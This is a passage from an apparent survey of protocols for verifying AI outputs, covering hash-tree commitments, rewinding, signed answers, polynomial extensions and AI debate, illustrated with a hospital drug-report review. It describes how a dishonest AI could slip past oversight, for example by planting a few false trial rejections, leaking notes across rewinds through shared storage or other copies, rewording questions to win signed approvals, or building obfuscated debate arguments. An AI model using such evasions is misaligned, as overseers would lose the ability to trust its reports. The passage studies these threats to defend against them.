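A laptop can rerun a procedure with 10,000 recorded answers in seconds, so in the drug report only robustness and sampling save human time. The protocols of Chen and colleagues are for computations too long for the overseer to rerun or even read, such as one with billions of ordinary steps between human judgments. The overseer still makes random checks, but the AI proves facts about the record instead of sending all of it.

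The most efficient of these protocols uses a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, where nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The AI fingerprints every row of its record, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left, which it sends to the overseer. This commits the AI to its record, because changing a row without changing the final fingerprint would require finding two files with the same fingerprint. To reveal one row out of 10,000 later, the AI sends the row and about 14 fingerprints. The overseer's computer uses these to calculate the final fingerprint and compares it with the one she holds. Cryptographers call this arrangement of fingerprints a hash tree.

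Next, the AI proves that it knows a record matching the final fingerprint, and that running the computation with the recorded answers produces exactly the recorded questions and the claimed result. This statement doesn't involve the oracle, so the AI can prove it with short messages using Kilian's protocol, a standard method from 1992. The overseer then samples 2/ε rows, which is 40 when ε is 5%, and the AI reveals them. A person answers those 40 questions.

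Checking 40 rows misses a false result with probability at most 0.95^40, or about 13%. Chen and colleagues state a looser bound of 1/2 on this probability, which is called the soundness error. Checking 90 rows lowers it to about 1%, plus a negligible chance that the AI breaks the cryptography.

Cryptography protects the overseer only against an AI with limited computing power. To remove this condition, Chen and colleagues use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few rows of a long record. The verifier will probably reject a record that differs in many rows from every acceptable one, but it may accept a record that differs in only a few. Robustness makes this weak guarantee sufficient, because when the claimed result is false, the true record differs in more than a fraction ε of its rows from every record that would support the claim.

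This version needs no commitment if none of the computation's questions depends on the answer to an earlier one, as with five fixed questions about each of 2,000 listed studies. The input and the oracle then determine the true record. After exchanging messages with the AI about the record as a whole, the overseer names the rows she wants to read, and the AI supplies them. A person answers each of the questions in those rows, and an ordinary interactive proof confirms that the computation produces those questions at those rows. An AI that passes both tests has supplied the true rows, except with small probability.

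### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The ordinary proof in that last step fails when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the pharmacologist identifies each trial's main outcome at level 1, then judges at level 2 whether the trial measured that outcome properly. Nobody can derive the level 2 questions from the list of trials alone, because they depend on her level 1 answers.

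Another proof of proximity is the natural remedy, but it would show only that the sampled level 2 questions follow from some list of answers close to the true level 1 list, and there are many such lists. Even if the final result is robust to small changes in the list, the level 2 questions may not be, since one changed answer at level 1 can change several of them. The AI could therefore wait to see which level 2 rows the overseer samples, then choose whichever list suits it best.

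Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI send a checksum of each level's list at the start. They take the checksum from an error-correcting code, so at most one list close to the true list can match the checksum the AI sent.

For example, a list might have five yes-or-no answers, of which at most one may be wrong, and a checksum made up of the number of yeses and the sum of their positions. The list yes, no, yes, yes, no has the checksum (3, 8). Changing the answer in position 2 gives (4, 10), and changing position 5 gives (4, 13). No two lists within one change of the original share both numbers. Tolerating more wrong answers requires a longer checksum, with two numbers for each wrong answer tolerated. For 5% of 10,000 rows, that is on the order of 1,000 numbers per level, whereas a hash tree needs only one short fingerprint. But the checksum works even against an AI with unlimited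 computing power, because no other nearby list has the same checksum.

The protocol then works backwards through the levels. The AI proves that the claimed result follows from all the lists together and that the lists fit their checksums. The overseer samples rows from every level, and a person answers the questions in them. The AI must then prove that the sampled questions at the last level follow from the lists at earlier levels, which requires new samples from those lists. This continues down to level 1, where the questions follow from the input and an ordinary proof is enough.

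Each level adds another proof and more human judgments. The levels also share the total tolerance for wrong answers, which makes the proofs about early levels stricter and requires more sampling. With five levels, the protocol takes about eleven times as many human judgments as with one, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the hash-tree protocol, extra levels add no human judgments, because the AI commits to the whole record before the overseer draws any rows.

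### Comparing the protocols

In the table below, the two proofs have a soundness error of 2^−σ, so an error of 1% corresponds to a σ of about 7. D is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the previous one's result. The entries for the proofs omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Human judgments | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, all questions known in advance | σ/ε | D | any AI |
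| Proof, questions in d levels | σd/ε | dD | any AI |
| Hash tree, either kind of question | 2/ε per run | a fixed number | an AI that cannot break the hash function |

If human time is the main constraint, the hash tree is the best choice for questions that depend on one another. The proofs also require more computing from the overseer. Part of that work grows with D times the number of wrong answers the computation can tolerate, so a more robust computation saves human judgments but may need longer messages. Guan and colleagues note that the verifier still does substantially more work in these protocols than in debate, and that none of them has been implemented. Their own protocol rewinds the AI to an earlier state instead of using a commitment. A fourth protocol, by Chen and colleagues, drops robustness and relies on mathematical structure in the oracle.

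### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle stands for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much anyway. This is a good reason to design tasks to be robust, but it doesn't make existing tasks robust. In their own contract example, one passage can ruin the contract. Searching a program for a back door, or a patient's file for one dangerous drug interaction, poses the same problem. Sampling can expose work that is bad throughout, such as a contract with fifty faulty passages out of 1,000, but it will probably miss a single well-placed fault.

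A few false answers could reverse the drug report's conclusion. Suppose the AI keeps 60 of the 2,000 studies, and that wrongly rejecting 40 unfavourable trials is enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". The AI can leave all 40 in its list and record one false answer about each, for example that the trial lasted less than six weeks. That makes 40 wrong answers out of 10,000, or 0.4%. Ninety random checks would have only about a 30% chance of finding at least one of them, and a 99% chance would take nearly 1,100 checks.

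She can do better by sampling from the 1,940 rejections and checking only the answer that disqualified each sampled study, since one disqualifying answer is enough to reject a study. The 40 false rejections are 2% of this list, so about 210 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Checking all five judgments for each of the 60 included trials adds 300 checks and brings the total to about 85 hours. She should also check every decision that much else depends on, such as the choice of outcome, rather than rely on the sample to include it.

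Guan and colleagues measured robustness in a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that uses six pixels of an image to predict whether it shows a given digit. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation took a majority vote over many views of one image. In the median case, 30% to 32% of the answers could change without changing the result, whether the vote used 256 views or 67 million. The median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80 across that range, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion.

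The researchers had chosen 50 images whose 256-view vote was correct and at least 12.5% robust. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that more complex tasks are robust. They also point out that the verifier could settle a plain majority vote without a prover by polling about as many views itself. A prover is useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. Chen and colleagues leave testing which realistic oversight tasks are robust to future work.

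### Does asking several people make a task robust?

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, may make many tasks robust. This doesn't work for the contract. With one judgment per passage, an AI has to falsify 1 answer in 1,000 to hide one bad passage. If five people judge each passage, it has to falsify three of the five answers about that passage, out of 5,000 in all. The share of false answers falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, and a 99% chance of finding one takes about 3,900 checks instead of 990. Adding more people doesn't help, because the AI never has to falsify more than a bare majority of the answers about one passage. Asking several people does reduce the effect of individual mistakes, which is a separate problem.

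Redundancy would have to spread the effect of a bad passage over many answers. Reviewers could judge batches of 50 passages, chosen so that each passage appears in 5% of the batches. One bad passage would then spoil 5% of the verdicts, and 90 checks would be enough. But reviewers would have to read 4,500 passages to make those checks, and the whole contract has only 1,000.

No method of this kind can work for every task. If redundancy could make every computation robust with moderate extra computation and the same oracle, the hash-tree protocol could check them all with a few dozen judgments, which the theorem of Barbara and colleagues rules out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to state precisely which tasks redundancy can help.

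### Specifying the computation

All of these protocols assume that the overseer has a description of the computation but lacks the means to carry it out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave open the case where no description exists because nobody knows how to do the task the AI is learning.

The drug report meets this condition because its method is a written procedure. If an AI just reads the literature and declares that the drug probably works, the pharmacologist has no definite list of questions to sample. The AI could write its own procedure, but then the check would show only that the AI had followed it. If the AI chose the six-week minimum because most of the unfavourable trials were shorter, every sampled answer would be correct and the conclusion would still be misleading. The hospital can prevent this by settling the procedure before the AI begins its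 search, if someone there knows enough about trials to write a good one.

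## Extending single-AI checks with rewinding, signed records and structured data

For sampling to work, the procedure must be settled and its result robust, and the AI must commit to its record before the overseer draws her sample. She does not need the commitment if she controls the machine on which the AI runs. Nor does she need robustness if her sources sign their answers or if the data have a suitable mathematical structure.

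### Rewinding the AI between questions

An overseer who runs the AI on her own server can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The AI then answers each question without having seen the others. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

Rewinding serves the same purpose as the fingerprint in the hash-tree protocol. An AI that always answers from the same saved state has one fixed reply to each possible question, so its replies form a fixed record even if it never writes them down. Suppose the overseer asks whether trial 312 passed and how many trials passed in all. An AI that sees both questions can adjust the count to suit its answer about trial 312. If the overseer instead rewinds the AI to the same saved state before each question, both replies are already fixed, and a check can expose inconsistencies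 between them.

For robust computations, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The AI carries out the procedure and records every answer it attributes to the pharmacologist, along with the result of every intermediate step. It expands this record with an error-correcting code, so that two different records differ in a large share of their positions. It keeps the expanded record instead of sending it.
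2. The overseer's computer exchanges short messages with the AI and reads a few positions of the expanded record. This tests whether the record is close to one that follows the procedure and ends with the claimed result. Before each reading, the computer restores the AI to the moment at which it fixed the record.
3. The computer draws about 1.8/ε of the pharmacologist's questions at random and recovers each question, with the AI's answer, from the expanded record.
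4. A person answers the drawn questions. The overseer accepts if the tests succeed and all the answers match.

When ε is 5%, step 3 draws 36 questions. If the claimed result is false, the test in step 2 misses a bad record with probability at most 1/12, step 3 recovers something other than the recorded answers with probability at most 1/12, and the 36 questions all miss the false answers with probability at most 1/6. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/3. Five complete runs would reduce it to 0.4% but require 180 human judgments. Strengthening the automatic tests, which use no human time, and then asking 90 questions once would give an error of about 1% with half as many human judgments.

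The hash-tree protocol also needs 90 judgments for that error, so rewinding saves no human time over it, but rewinding doesn't rely on cryptography. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is bringing under closer scrutiny. Rewinding does save human time over the earlier protocols that avoid cryptography, because the number of judgments no longer grows with the number of levels of dependent questions.

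The theorem covers any computation that asks short questions and is ε-robust on the input at hand. The overseer's computer first reads the procedure once, and can reuse this preparation for every later report that follows the same procedure. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the protocol then has these properties:

- An honest AI always gets a correct result accepted. A cheating AI gets a wrong one accepted with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power.
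- The overseer consults the oracle a number of times proportional to 1/ε.
- Her computing time depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, but not on the number of steps in the computation.
- The honest AI needs time proportional to the size of the computation, plus a term proportional to 1/ε.

Theorists had long obtained a similar effect by questioning two provers that cannot communicate. One answers all the questions, and the other answers one of them, chosen at random, as a cross-check. This gives a much weaker guarantee than rewinding. If a rewinding protocol asks the AI 100 questions and catches a false claim two times in three, the two-prover version guarantees only a 1 in 150 chance of catching it.

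### Memory outside the restored state

The guarantee fails if the AI keeps any memory that the overseer does not restore. For example, an AI agent with access to a shared folder could write a note that the overseer had asked about trial 312, then read it after being rewound. It could also store the information in a database or send it to another running copy of itself. The saved state also has to include the seed for the AI's random choices.

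The overseer therefore has to cut the AI off from the network and from any storage she can't restore. She can look for leaks by asking the same question from the same saved state several times, with different questions in between. If the replies differ, something was not restored. Matching replies don't rule out a leak, because the AI may use its notes only when they help.

A developer training its own model can rewind it, and so can a hospital that runs a model on its own hardware or in a virtual machine. A hospital that reaches the AI through a vendor's website has to trust the vendor to restore its earlier state, and the vendor may want the report to pass.

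Rewinding also doesn't affect the pharmacologist. The theorem treats her as a fixed function, whose answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier questions, so it can't cover judgments that shift with what she has just read, such as whether trial 312 is better than most. It can't cover a single judgment that decides the whole result either, because the protocol still needs robustness.

### Two tests of rewinding

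Guan and colleagues timed their protocol on the majority votes over six-pixel views of handwritten digits. At the largest size, 2^26 (about 67 million) views, the overseer made roughly 840,000 times fewer oracle queries than a direct count would need.

| Views in the vote | Oracle queries by the overseer | Time for a direct count | Overseer's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms |
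| 1 million | 76 | 0.24 ms | 0.95 ms |
| 4 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 17 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms |

Checking became faster than recounting at about seven million views. That threshold is high because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so a direct count only had to look them up, which took about a quarter of a nanosecond each. If every answer took a pharmacologist ten minutes, the protocol would save time on any vote with more than about 80 answers. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count at the larger sizes. This ratio would also shrink if each answer took longer to produce.

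The second experiment used no oracle. It tested Flock, one of the fastest existing proof systems, on batches of BLAKE3, a standard hash function. Flock normally makes the prover commit to its record with a hash tree. When rewinding replaced this commitment, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, and the largest batch took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

Part of this gain comes from skipping the hash tree and expanding only the rows the overseer asks to read. The rest comes from a lower security setting. A prover that builds a Flock proof alone can retry in private until a false proof passes, so Flock is designed to make an attack take about 2^128 attempts. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the overseer sees it, so the researchers accepted an error of about 2^−42.

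In both experiments the prover was an ordinary program, and the researchers assumed that saving and restoring its state added no overhead. A large AI model would have to copy its state before every reading, and nobody has measured how much overhead that would add in this protocol.

### Signed answers

A digital signature lets the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm the mark. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid mark for a new message. If a trial registry signed each of its replies together with the question, the AI could prove that it had used real replies. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* and Goldwasser and Kalai independently propose this idea, building on earlier work with signed oracles, and both show that signed replies remove the need for robustness.

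In the simplest version, the AI hands over its full record with a signature on every answer. A program reruns the procedure and checks the signatures without consulting the source. The cheating prover in the impossibility theorem succeeds by pretending that the oracle gave one different answer. Here it would have to forge a signature on that answer, so a result that one answer can reverse is as safe as a vote won by a wide margin.

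This would help with the weakest part of the drug report, the forty unfavourable trials. If the hospital fixes the search terms and the registry signs the list of results, the AI can't leave those trials off the list. It could still reject them on false grounds. But suppose signed registry entries settle three of the five questions about each study, including whether the trial lasted six weeks, and rule out 1,500 of the 2,000 studies. If the AI keeps 60 of the rest and rejects the other 440 on the two questions that need a pharmacologist, any false rejections must be among those 440. She then needs about 46 checks, instead of 210, for a 99% chance of finding at least one of forty false rejections. Checking both judgments for each of the 60 included trials adds 120 checks, and the total time falls from about 85 hours to 28.

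The signed question should name the version of the database, as Goldwasser and Kalai suggest. Otherwise the AI could use a genuine reply from before the unfavourable trials appeared. A signature shows only who gave an answer, so if the registry has the wrong duration for a trial, the signed entry will be wrong too.

An overseer can use signed answers when the source is willing to sign and she trusts it to sign only genuine answers. The source can be a database, a laboratory, or trusted hardware that runs a model and signs its outputs. People can also sign their judgments, but they still have to make just as many, because the AI needs a signed answer to every question in the computation. A pharmacologist who signed answers to all 10,000 questions would spend almost 1,700 hours on them. Signatures suit judgments that someone has already made for another reason, such as a physician's entries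 in a medical record.

They also work badly for judgments that vary. If a pharmacologist wrongly approves a flawed trial 5% of the time, an AI that submits the trial to her ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one signed approval. The signer in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* returns the same signature whenever a question is repeated, so the AI gains nothing by repeating it exactly. The AI can still reword the question unless the procedure fixes the wording.

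### Checking a result without seeing the data

Sometimes the overseer must not see the evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a drug molecule. A prospective partner wants to confirm that the molecule passed its laboratory tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. A check is zero-knowledge if the partner learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Spot checks are not zero-knowledge, because asking the laboratory about a molecule requires naming it.

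The paper proves that, without signatures, no method can make every such check private. In one example, a table has a row for each possible molecule and a column for each of 20 tests, where a zero means a pass. The entries are random, and the claim is that some row contains only zeros. With 2^20 (about a million) rows, there is a 37% chance that no such row exists. In that case, a cheating AI can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise behave as an honest AI would.

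The partner can detect this only by asking the laboratory about the chosen molecule, so a sound protocol must usually lead the partner to ask. But the partner can't tell a cheating AI from an honest one before asking, so the protocol must lead to the same question when the AI is honest, and the partner then learns the real secret. Giving the partner much more time doesn't help, and neither does adding a second AI to challenge the first. If both AIs know the molecule, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only the first knows it, the second AI and the judge together are in the partner's position.

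Signatures let a verifier check the laboratory's answer without asking the laboratory the question. The company's AI keeps the signed test results to itself and proves that it holds a molecule, a full set of results and valid signatures on them. That claim is an ordinary mathematical statement that doesn't involve the laboratory, and cryptographers have known for decades how to prove such statements without revealing anything else. The construction needs only a secure hash function, and the proof is short even when the computation is long. The laboratory still sees the molecule, so the company has to trust the laboratory to keep it secret.

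### Proofs that grow with the work

AI systems often work on a task for weeks and take in new information along the way. For example, an AI might revise the drug report each time a new trial appears. Goldwasser and Kalai construct proofs for this situation, in an approach they call incrementally verifiable computation. The AI keeps a short proof of everything it has done so far and updates it after each step, without storing or repeating the earlier work.

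If the sources sign their answers, anyone can check such a proof, even an auditor without access to the sources. The proof doesn't require robustness. If a computation involves no arbitrary choices and its queries are short, the proof's length barely grows as the computation gets longer. The proof's security depends on Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors, which cryptographers believe is hard.

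Without signatures, Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol needs both robustness and a secret key. The overseer chooses at the start which answers she will check, and the setup hides her choice from the AI. For a finished computation, every check but the last multiplies the bound on the chance that she accepts a false result by 1 − ε, so at 5% robustness, 91 checks bring the bound to about 1%. The paper aims for a far smaller chance of error, and with a typical security parameter of 128, its protocol makes 2,560 checks. That many would be easy for a database to answer but not for a pharmacologist.

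Robustness is also harder to achieve when the proof has to hold at every stage, because the final result can be robust while the stages before it are not. A majority vote may stay the same despite hundreds of wrong answers, but a single wrong answer makes the running count of yeses wrong.

The key has to be secret because a cheating prover can defeat a fixed public rule, even on a majority vote. Suppose all 10,000 answers are yes, and the rule checks 100 of them. If the other 9,900 were no, the overseer would see the same 100 answers and wrongly accept a yes majority. The proof uses a misleading input like this for every possible public setup, so it applies only when the setup is much shorter than the input. Signatures avoid the problem because the AI would have to produce thousands of yes answers that the source never signed.

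### Data with a polynomial structure

An overseer also doesn't need robustness if her source is a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues prove that she then needs to query it only once, no matter how many times the AI queried it.

One can turn any table of data into such a polynomial. For example, a registry might label each of four trials with two bits, x and y, and record whether the trial was randomised.

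| Trial | x | y | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The polynomial P(x, y) = 1 − y + xy gives the right entry for all four trials. It also has values at points that match no trial, such as P(4, 1) = 4. This polynomial is a low-degree extension of the table. A table with a million entries needs 20 variables, and none of them needs a power above one.

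Now suppose the AI's computation looks up trial B and then trial D. The AI describes its queries with G(z) = (z − 1, 1), so that G(1) is the label of B and G(2) is the label of D. It describes the answers with F(z) = P(G(z)) = z − 1, which gives 0 for B and 1 for D. It commits to G and F, and proves that the procedure reaches the claimed result with these queries and answers. The overseer then picks a random number, say 5, and the AI reveals that G(5) = (4, 1) and F(5) = 4. The overseer queries the source for P(4, 1) and gets 4, matching F(5).

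To report falsely that D was not randomised, the AI needs a different F, with F(2) = 0. The protocol limits the degree of F, here to 2, and two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than two values of z. With arithmetic modulo a prime near one million, a random choice of z misses the lie about twice in a million times. In general, the chance of missing a false answer is at most the number of queries times the degree of the source, divided by the number of values the overseer can choose from. There is also a negligible risk that the AI breaks the cryptography behind the commitment.

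A single false answer among 10,000 changes F almost everywhere, whereas a spot check of the answers themselves would find it only if it happened to check that answer. The same effect restores the theorem IP = PSPACE, which fails for some oracles. Guan and colleagues note that the theorem holds again if the prover and verifier can also query the oracle's low-degree extension.

The one query can be slow to answer, because the value P(4, 1) isn't in the table and computing it generally uses every entry. This is quick for a million entries but a lot of work for the whole web. The overseer needs either her own copy of the data or an operator she trusts to do the calculation. The AI has more work too, because building F can take as many queries as the original computation made times the degree of the source. If the computation made 10,000 queries and the degree is 20, that is 200,000 queries.

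A pharmacologist can't answer the query, since the point (4, 1) doesn't describe a trial. The method can cover her judgments only once they are in a table. If she and her colleagues had already assessed all 2,000 studies for an earlier review, the hospital could extend that table and use it to check every later report on the same studies. A new trial would still need a new judgment. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling sources that a simple machine-learning model can learn, which might eventually include some human judgments. The overseer would then be checking the AI against a model of the pharmacologist, so any mistakes the model makes about her judgments would carry over into the check.

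## Adding a second AI that looks for errors

The checks on a single AI each need something extra, such as a robust result, control of the AI's machine, signed sources or data with a polynomial structure. Debate uses a second AI instead. If one false judgment among 10,000 could reverse the drug report's conclusion, the pharmacologist would have to redo nearly all of them on her own. But if a second AI has gone through the record and objects to row 7,214, she only has to check that row.

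The critic is the AI that looks for errors in the prover's answer. It saves the pharmacologist time only if it can find the error and has a reason to report it. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate for this reason. They object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful, whereas their own protocols work no matter how dishonest the prover is.

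A critic may also help with hidden evidence if it can produce something the overseer can verify. If it has searched the registry itself, it can name one of the forty trials missing from the prover's list, and the pharmacologist can look that trial up. But *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

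### Following one line of argument

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training game. Two AIs see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner based on which gave the most true and useful information.

In the paper's example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and then prefers Alaska until the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Her opinion changes with each statement, so the debate should continue until one AI has no further reply, even if she feels sure much earlier. The AIs never discuss beaches or temperatures, because they follow a single line of argument and an AI that abandons its line loses.

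Irving and colleagues studied how much a judge could learn this way by replacing the person with a program that runs in polynomial time and giving the AIs unlimited computing power. Without help, the program can settle only the problems it can solve itself. If one AI shows it a solution, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If a second AI can reply to the first, the program can also settle questions of the form "is there a move that no reply can refute?", and each further exchange widens the range further. With polynomially many exchanges and best play on both sides, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and finding the exact number of primes below an enormous number.

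Counting primes shows how the judge can check a stronger prover. Suppose the prover claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. The judge asks how the seven divide. The prover says four are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. The critic disputes the three.
2. The prover says one of these is between 8 and 11 and two are between 12 and 15. The critic disputes the two.
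3. The prover says one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. The critic disputes the second.
4. The prover has to name a number and says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3.

The judge has done some addition and checked one number. Each exchange halves the range, so 100 exchanges are enough for all the numbers below 2^100, which no judge could count through. The critic has the harder job, because it has to know which half contains the false count, and the theorem assumes that it does.

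Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when the computation queries an oracle. The argument narrows to one step, and if that step is a question about trial 312, the pharmacologist can answer it.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that debate can work on a large class of problems without unlimited computing power, which real AIs don't have. In their doubly-efficient debate, the prover writes out every step of the computation, the critic points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest AI does little more work than the computation itself takes, the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The computation's result doesn't have to be robust to altered answers. The protocol handles the odd-or-even computation,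 on which every efficient single-prover protocol fails, because the critic can point to the altered answer.

Human answers vary, however, so in the protocol for random answers the prover gives probabilities. The prover might claim that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in trial 312. The two AIs then select the answer to record using a random number they generate together, so that neither can choose the outcome. If the critic disputes the 75%, the judge asks many raters the question and compares their answers with the prover's figure.

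This creates a new risk that small errors will add up. An error of 1 in 10,000 in a single probability is very hard to detect, but 10,000 such errors may change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no rater probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K².

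Suppose the result is a majority vote over a very large number of questions, and raters would answer yes to each with probability 2/3. Overturning the vote would require every probability to fall by about 1/6, so K is about 6. If the probability is instead 51%, a fall of just over one percentage point is enough, so K is close to 100 and the bound on the number of human judgments is almost 280 times as large. The constants are also a problem, because even when K is 1, the published protocol has the judge estimate the disputed probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million answers. A practical version would need a much looser tolerance than the proof uses.

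### How little the judge has to read

A judge who checks only one step still has to find the right step to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this work in bits. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the fewest bits a judge can inspect, counting both the input and the debate, and still always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

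For a function computed by a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The prover writes down the output of every gate. The critic writes the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads that number, then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. With a million gates, the critic's message has 20 bits and the judge reads 23. If the critic names gate 600,000, and it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and a claimed output of 1, the prover loses.

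The judge can't do much better. If each bit she reads determines where she looks next, reading 20 bits can take her to at most about a million different places. To compute a function that depends on all n bits of its input, she therefore has to read at least log₂(n) of them. If she chooses at random where to look and needs to be right only two times in three, she saves at most about three bits.

The main theorem is that the functions for which the number of bits grows in proportion to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra help for each input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But that figure is the minimum. If the judge's procedure for deciding the debate needs a circuit of n² gates, which is a trillion here, the same method takes 43 bits.

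These bits also aren't human judgments. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look. The result again assumes AIs with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how many queries the judge would need if the debaters had realistic limits or if the computation depended on human values.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prover can't always write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. In that case, the prover has to reveal its argument piece by piece, as in the prime-counting debate. It splits the claim into sub-claims, the critic picks one to dispute, and the prover splits that one further.

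In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on trials of such debates with people as debaters and judges. It found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. A fast test proves that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none, by choosing a number X and claiming that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If the opponent guesses, the debater divides the range again. There are roughly 2^1,024 candidates for the smaller factor, so guessing has almost no chance of success.

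Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who might see that factoring is much harder than checking a primality test. The arguments from their physics debates worried them more. To defend a wrong answer, a debater chooses a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater treats the sub-claim as established and repeats the process. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but the debater doesn't know where.

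Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones about the same kind of question. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and where the argument stopped, the largest disagreement between the two sides was 100% confidence against 96%. A dishonest critic can therefore attack a sound argument by insisting that it has a mistake somewhere, which is all that an honest critic can say about a flawed one. If the judge checks a few claims, those claims will nearly always hold up in both cases.

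Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough, or robust enough, for random checking to expose a flaw. They also believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. The drug report is small enough because a critic can go through 10,000 rows, but a recommendation that rests on billions of unwritten steps may be too large.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

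A critic that can't locate a flaw may still be able to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to contain it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, base a protocol on this, in which the critic acts as an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
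3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how their answers depend on one another. The prover gains if these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. At the bottom, a person's answer takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

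The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small initial reward, which is larger on average when its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one sub-claim is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator says that the main claim is false, that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent. If the prover picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 when it is right and losing 0.9 when it is wrong. Its average gain is zero, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

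Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can give the same reply when all ten sub-claims are true. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim. The protocol compensates by multiplying the payments by a factor ρ in each round, so that exposing a small error later makes up for earlier losses. This works if the argument is ρ-stable. If each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. Ten sub-claims that must all hold give a ρ of 10. (The original 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. The version of July 2026 fixes this.)

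An honest prover may lose if its only argument is less stable than ρ, but a dishonest prover gains nothing on average from an unstable argument, because the proof of soundness doesn't rely on stability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats instability as something that reduces usefulness rather than safety.

At equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, but the conditions for this are strict. With an ε of 1%, a ρ of 4 and three rounds of splitting, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions if at most about 1 question in 25,600 lacks a stable argument and at most the same share involve sub-claims the prover can't answer. The estimator also needs a lot of computing power. The bound on its size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split, and for ten sub-claims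 that factor is about a billion. The proof constructs a good estimator using the true answers, so it shows that one exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

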